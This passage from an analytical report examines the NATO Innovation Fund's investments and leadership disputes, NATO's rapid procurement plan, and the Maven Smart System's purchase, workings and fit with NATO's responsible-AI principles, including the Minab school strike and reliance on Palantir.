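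Its holdings now include more than 30 companies, by the count in Nordic Defence Sector's *Canada to join NATO Innovation Fund with €64.6 million* (2026). Among them are:

- Tekever, whose surveillance drones have flown in Ukraine;
- Kraken, which builds uncrewed naval vessels;
- ARX Robotics, a German maker of uncrewed ground vehicles;
- Isar Aerospace, a German rocket company;
- RevEng.AI, which checks the security of AI-generated software.

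The NATO Innovation Fund reports in *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission* that it has attracted EUR 1.52 billion in co-investment. Some of those investors would probably have invested anyway, so the figure does not measure how much extra money the fund brought in.

Returns take years because most start-ups earn little for their investors and a few successes have to pay for the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund puts EUR 10 million into each of ten companies. Six fail, three are eventually sold for what the fund paid, and one is sold after ten years for fifteen times as much:

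- money invested: 10 × EUR 10 million = EUR 100 million;
- money back: 3 × EUR 10 million + EUR 150 million = EUR 180 million.

The fund has made 1.8 times its money over the ten years, or about 6% a year. But until it sells its one big success, it has recovered at most EUR 30 million of its EUR 100 million and looks like a failure. The NATO Innovation Fund has a life of 15 years and made its first investments only recently, so its financial record is still little evidence of success or failure. Military use can be judged sooner. On its own website, the NATO fund cites Tekever's deployment in Ukraine and a Luxembourg defence contract for the materials company Uplift360.

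An investor with a board seat could ask a start-up for test records and safeguards long before a ministry signs a contract. The NATO Innovation Fund, which issued its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* in June 2026, promises to guide its companies on the "sustainable, secure, and ethical deployment" of their technology. But the fund's public outline of how it invests does not make compliance with NATO's six AI principles a condition of funding.

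### Departures and a disputed chairmanship

Four of the NATO Innovation Fund's five founding partners, who choose its investments, left between July 2024 and August 2025. *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two* (Sraders and Pratty, 2025) reported the fourth departure and the arrival of two new partners from BMW's investment arm and a Dutch venture firm. One founding partner later took legal action over pay, according to Sifted.

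Sifted's anonymous sources blamed the fund's design. Governments committed the money first, then a board took office, and then the investors voted on partners who had never worked together. One source said most countries were trying to force the fund to invest at home. Another said the partners and the board struggled to agree on which technologies to back and how much to put into other funds. Fiona Murray, then the vice chair, replied that turnover was normal in a new organisation and that the fund had hired its team "quite quickly". Both accounts may be true, but losing four of five partners is a lot for a fund whose investments need long-term attention.

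The more serious criticism concerned Klaus Hommels, the first chair. Hommels had founded the venture firm Lakestar, which held shares in Isar Aerospace and ARX Robotics, as the NATO fund did, and was reportedly raising its own defence fund. Critics worried that he could gain privately from a public fund's decisions or information. Murray said that the board had managed any actual or perceived conflict, and the fund "categorically" denied that board members improperly influenced its investments. Some overlap was hard to avoid, since Europe has few rocket companies. Sifted's investigation did not show that Hommels steered any particular investment, but a public fund still has good reason to avoid a chair who runs a competing investment firm.

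In September 2025 Murray became chair and Hommels became head of a new advisory council (NATO Innovation Fund, 2025). Sifted pointed out that Hommels had left the board but was still connected to the fund. Ari Kristinn Jónsson, a former NASA researcher and board member, became the fund's first president in April 2026. The president is responsible for running daily operations and helping the fund's companies find military customers (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026).

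The fund's leaders met the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026 to discuss how to strengthen the defence and security innovation ecosystem (NATO, 2026). *NATO's €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Murray and Jónsson briefed the Allies and that the heads of Isar Aerospace and the Expeditions Fund also spoke. The fund had invested in both, so the Council heard from beneficiaries rather than from start-ups that had failed to find a buyer. The public accounts of the meeting mention no decision.

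### From a prototype to large orders

A start-up can win a grant, pass its tests, raise money and still fail for lack of orders. Armed forces hesitate to depend on a company that has never produced in quantity, and investors hesitate to pay for a factory until the company has a large contract. In the report it published when its chair changed, the NATO Innovation Fund estimated that Europe was short of 50,000 interceptor drones, while leading defence companies had order backlogs of more than five years. The fund has an interest in showing that start-ups are needed, but long backlogs give governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

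Allied leaders endorsed the Innovation Scale-Up Package in Ankara to close this gap. It has three parts.

NATO published a combined list of what Allies need, the first such list made public, so that companies and investors can see where orders might come from. It also launched a pilot catalogue of new products that are ready to buy. The list helps companies choose what to build, but banks are unlikely to lend against it as they would against a signed contract.

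On financing, NATO issued a call to private investors. The NATO Innovation Fund joined, along with banks including Barclays, BNP Paribas, Citi and Deutsche Bank, and reported that the group had "already mobilized" USD 217 billion for defence and security (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). As the wording indicates, that money predates the package, and it covers the whole defence sector, where start-ups have to compete with established manufacturers.

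A new scheme called the NATO Engine is meant to give companies access to existing factories, especially civilian ones. A drone maker could use a car plant's spare capacity instead of spending years building its own factory. The scheme suits simple drones better than products that need secure facilities or specialised explosives work, and it helps only companies that already have a product to make in bulk.

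As NATO describes it, the package does not oblige any Ally to place an order. National governments make that decision, and in the 2025 Rapid Adoption Action Plan they agreed to bring new products into service within 24 months.

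## Faster purchasing and the Maven Smart System

The Rapid Adoption Action Plan is NATO's attempt to shorten the time between a military need and a product that meets it. Allied leaders endorsed it in The Hague on 25 June 2025. Three months earlier, NATO had made one of its fastest purchases ever, the Maven Smart System from the American data company Palantir. Maven combines military data and uses AI to support planning and targeting, so it is a good case for examining whether the six principles affect what NATO buys.

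### Why defence purchasing is slow

In a traditional purchase, officials write detailed requirements, run a competition, sign a contract, wait for the product, and then test and certify it. Each stage begins when the last one ends. This process protects public money and makes sense for a warship that will serve for 40 years, but it works badly for software. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) said that armed forces typically take years to buy, certify and deploy software, and that it is usually out of date by then.

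NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis and sets three time limits:

- three months for market research;
- 12 months for testing and integration, once an Ally has found a possible product;
- 24 months in all, from identifying the need to acquiring and integrating the product.

If the stages run one after another, about nine months remain for everything else, including the contract. All three limits apply only "in general", and a footnote allows them to vary with the maturity of the technology. In one passage Allies should integrate the product within 24 months, but in another they need only "begin integration" by then. Under the second wording, a ministry could count a purchase as on time before any unit could use it.

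Allies also agreed to change how they buy technology. Where appropriate, they will describe a problem and let companies propose solutions, instead of fixing every requirement at the start. They will try to create dedicated funds for quick purchases and to remove contract terms that shut out new suppliers. Under a planned Innovation Support Partnership, Allies could buy a product that another member's innovation agency had already chosen in a competition, without holding their own competition. NATO also planned training for purchasing officials and "Innovation Badges" for products that have passed trials.

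The plan consists of recommendations, best practices and shared objectives that governments are responsible for carrying out, but none of this legally binds Allies. It includes no penalty for exceeding a limit and no requirement to publish how long purchases take.

In its only sentence on responsible use, the plan states that Allies will adopt new products in accordance with international law and the Principles of Responsible Use, among other norms. The same paragraph calls on them to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". That mainly means the risk of wasting money on a product that fails, but a ministry also takes a procedural risk when it shortens a trial, and soldiers or civilians may bear the consequences. The badges will not establish that a product complies with the principles, because they certify testing, security vetting and maturity, and the plan does not make compliance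 a condition for earning one.

A year later, NATO had activity to report but could not show that purchasing times had shortened. Its Innovation Scale-Up Package of July 2026 said that the first round of Task Force X, which puts new technology alongside conventional forces, had succeeded in the Baltic. Allies also promised to aim for a larger share of new products in their forces, but gave neither the current share nor a target.

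A NATO official defended the 24-month limit in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, saying that forces could acquire off-the-shelf products in six to nine months, while quantum technology would probably take longer than 24 months. The official cited "empirical data", but the article contains no verifiable adoption times.

### How NATO bought Maven

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO had outlined the requirement, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency bought the system for Allied Command Operations, and NATO calls its version MSS NATO.

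NATO bought Maven without a competition. Rozouvan (2025) reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that a SHAPE representative confirmed Allies had agreed to buy from a single supplier and said Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO nations. This is a reasonable argument for buying quickly, but without a competition NATO lacks a comparison of Maven's accuracy and price with those of other systems. NATO has used competition elsewhere. In July 2026 it awarded three contracts for a new air command system, to Anduril, Palantir and Athea (NCIA, *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*, 2026).

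SHAPE first tried MSS NATO in an exercise in May 2025. The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs large NATO exercises, reported that Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, described the later exercise Steadfast Duel 2025 as the first real test. Joint Force Command Norfolk was due to start integrating the software in April or May 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

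On 22 June 2026, MSS NATO reached "full technical operational capability". SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) explains that NCIA found the software met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. NATO's Security Accreditation Board also cleared it for the classified network, so headquarters can use it in real missions as well as exercises.

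The process took about 21 months from requirement to full technical capability. That is within the limit in the action plan, although the plan did not yet exist when NATO signed the contract. But Maven was an easy case because NATO bought a mature product and adapted it. The Pentagon had founded Project Maven in 2017, and Palantir had worked on it since soon after Google withdrew in 2018. The timeline is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an Ally could bring a start-up's prototype into service.

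### How the software works

The most detailed public account describes the American version. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen draw on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike goes through these steps:

1. **Data come in.** The platform gathers drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and displays them on one map. The version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
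2. **Models label objects.** Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each one.
3. **A person checks the labels.** Analysts confirm or reject what the models have found.
4. **The system ranks options for a strike.** It compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. **A person orders the strike**, from the same screen.
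6. **Sensors show the result.** The user watches the effects through the same kinds of feeds that found the target.

Much of the gain comes from joining these steps. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Analysts can now also use large language models to ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections collected over time.

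NATO has confirmed that its own version performs part of this sequence. NCIA says the system uses language models and other machine learning for intelligence fusion, targeting, battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions. SHAPE adds that the platform connects command systems across NATO and has automated the enemy's responses in exercises. Neither statement mentions ranking weapons or ordering a strike from the screen. NATO may be moving towards those functions, since Colonel David has spoken of connecting a multinational "sensor-shooter kill chain", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. NATO already uses the system to track Russian troops and plan operations, according to a report in The Times relayed by 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026).

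The language models also differ. The American version has relied on Anthropic's Claude. SHAPE says that MSS NATO supports models from companies such as France's Mistral and America's Meta, and can work with any other model.

### Speed and the school in Minab

The best-known measurement of Maven's speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell in the Iraq War, which had more than 2,000. Not all of this difference is due to Maven, because sensors and communications had improved for two decades and an exercise lacks some of the confusion of war.

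In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. CSIS puts this at ten times what was possible before. Jessica Dorsey, a Dutch university lecturer, called the pace worrying and pointed to 5,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026). These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a single decision, because many teams work at once and planners may have studied some targets for months. They also don't show whether the targets were the right ones.

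At least one strike in that war went wrong, killing about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

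Both accounts could be accurate. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software could have displayed the record correctly and an analyst could have confirmed it within seconds. Maven would have worked as designed and still helped to speed up a strike on the wrong place. Mande and Allen judge that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but they give no error rates, so this remains a judgement about what careful users can do.

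### MSS NATO and the six principles

NATO's purchase statement and its announcement of full capability don't mention the Principles of Responsible Use or the Data and AI Review Board. They therefore provide no evidence that the board reviewed MSS NATO, though they don't rule out an unpublished review or self-assessment. The public evidence doesn't show that MSS NATO breaches any of the principles or that it fully satisfies any of them.

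**Reliability** has the most evidence. NATO tested the software for a year, in several exercises, and NCIA confirmed that it met the requirements. However, the two statements do not include those requirements or any error rates. The security accreditation concerns the protection of classified information, not whether the models correctly label objects such as lorries.

The requirement for well-defined uses is harder to meet. Palantir's engineers supply the platform, but military staff build their own applications on it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that there were already almost 50 applications when Colonel David spoke at a conference in Brussels, and that he expected hundreds of builders by the end of the year. Tests completed before an application is written cannot cover it. NATO could solve this by testing every application before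 officers rely on it, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

On **responsibility and accountability**, the American version at least requires a person to decide at two points. The important questions for NATO are who that person is and how long they have to decide. A mistaken strike might involve one Ally's drone, another's analyst, a third's aircraft, an American platform and a French language model. Unless governments have agreed beforehand who is responsible for each step, every government involved could reasonably blame another.

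There is less evidence on **explainability and traceability**. MSS NATO controls access by identity and need to know, which is a good basis for recording who saw what. An investigator would also need a log like the one in the satellite example, and NATO's two statements do not mention one. The Minab case shows why such a record matters. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

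On **governability**, Palantir says its customers have full operational control, so NATO can probably switch Maven off. It is less clear whether a headquarters could carry on afterwards. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, a headquarters that switched it off would have only 20 people to do that work. NATO would need to practise that situation, but its public accounts of the exercises describe what the software added rather than how staff coped without it.

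NATO's statements provide almost no basis for assessing **lawfulness** or **bias mitigation**. They include no legal opinion on the system's use in targeting and no error rates by region or type of object.

### Dependence on Palantir

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads Allied Command Transformation, told Politico in May 2026 that Palantir had "no real competitor". If he is right, NATO lost little by skipping a competition in 2025, but it also has no comparable supplier to turn to if it falls out with Palantir.

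Task Force Maven responds that the platform is open. Colonel David argues that AI aimed at a single system cannot give commanders the whole picture, and that NATO is "drowning with data". He told the conference in Brussels that his team of eight had integrated 15 systems in less than a year, along with products from French, German, Finnish and British companies. The DIANA accelerator then helped to choose ten prototypes for Maven from 425 applications. David also complained of a misinformation campaign against Palantir.

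The ten prototypes can support either side of the argument, because they give young European companies a direct route to NATO users but do so through Palantir's platform. The more applications and data feeds NATO attaches to that platform, the more work it would take to move to another.

European worries grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that restrictions on its American satellite service had stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones. Some officials suspected a political motive. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, responded that there were "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, Reuters). Customers could also run the software without Palantir staff.

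This assurance is clear on the narrow point, but it comes from the seller and does not cover slower forms of pressure. If a supplier stopped sending updates and security fixes, NATO's software would still run but would become less useful and less safe over time.

The Pentagon has already broken with one supplier to the American version. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused in 2026 to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not simply turn on other models, because integrating one into classified systems takes a lot of work. NATO's choice of several models should make such a break less disruptive, but it would not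 protect against a break with Palantir itself.

Allies have responded in different ways:

- **Germany** has not adopted Maven for its own forces. In April 2026 the head of its cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether such employees take part, and that they would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned.
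- **France** has tested its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions, AFCEA reports.
- **The Netherlands** was still evaluating Maven in July 2026, according to Kort.news, although it has used Palantir software on a small scale since 2010. Its House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, preferably from European contractors.
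- **Poland** signed a contract for Maven on 27 November 2026, worth about USD 300 million over five years.

Arcadia is the most concrete of the alternatives, but a test in one exercise does not show that it could replace a platform that has 15 connected systems and has been in use for a year. The Dutch deadline is ambitious for the same reason. Kort.news, summarising a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, concludes that no European alternative exists yet.

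Talks with Poland began in 2023, and the country will call its version Saturn (Jones, *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*, 2026). The defence ministry plans to use it for logistics, cyberdefence, training, reconnaissance and command (Warsaw Business Journal, *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*, 2026). The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, promised that all keys, servers and information would remain the exclusive property of the Polish armed forces (The News International, *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years*, 2026). That should keep outsiders away from Poland's data, but it does not give Poland a second company that can maintain the software.
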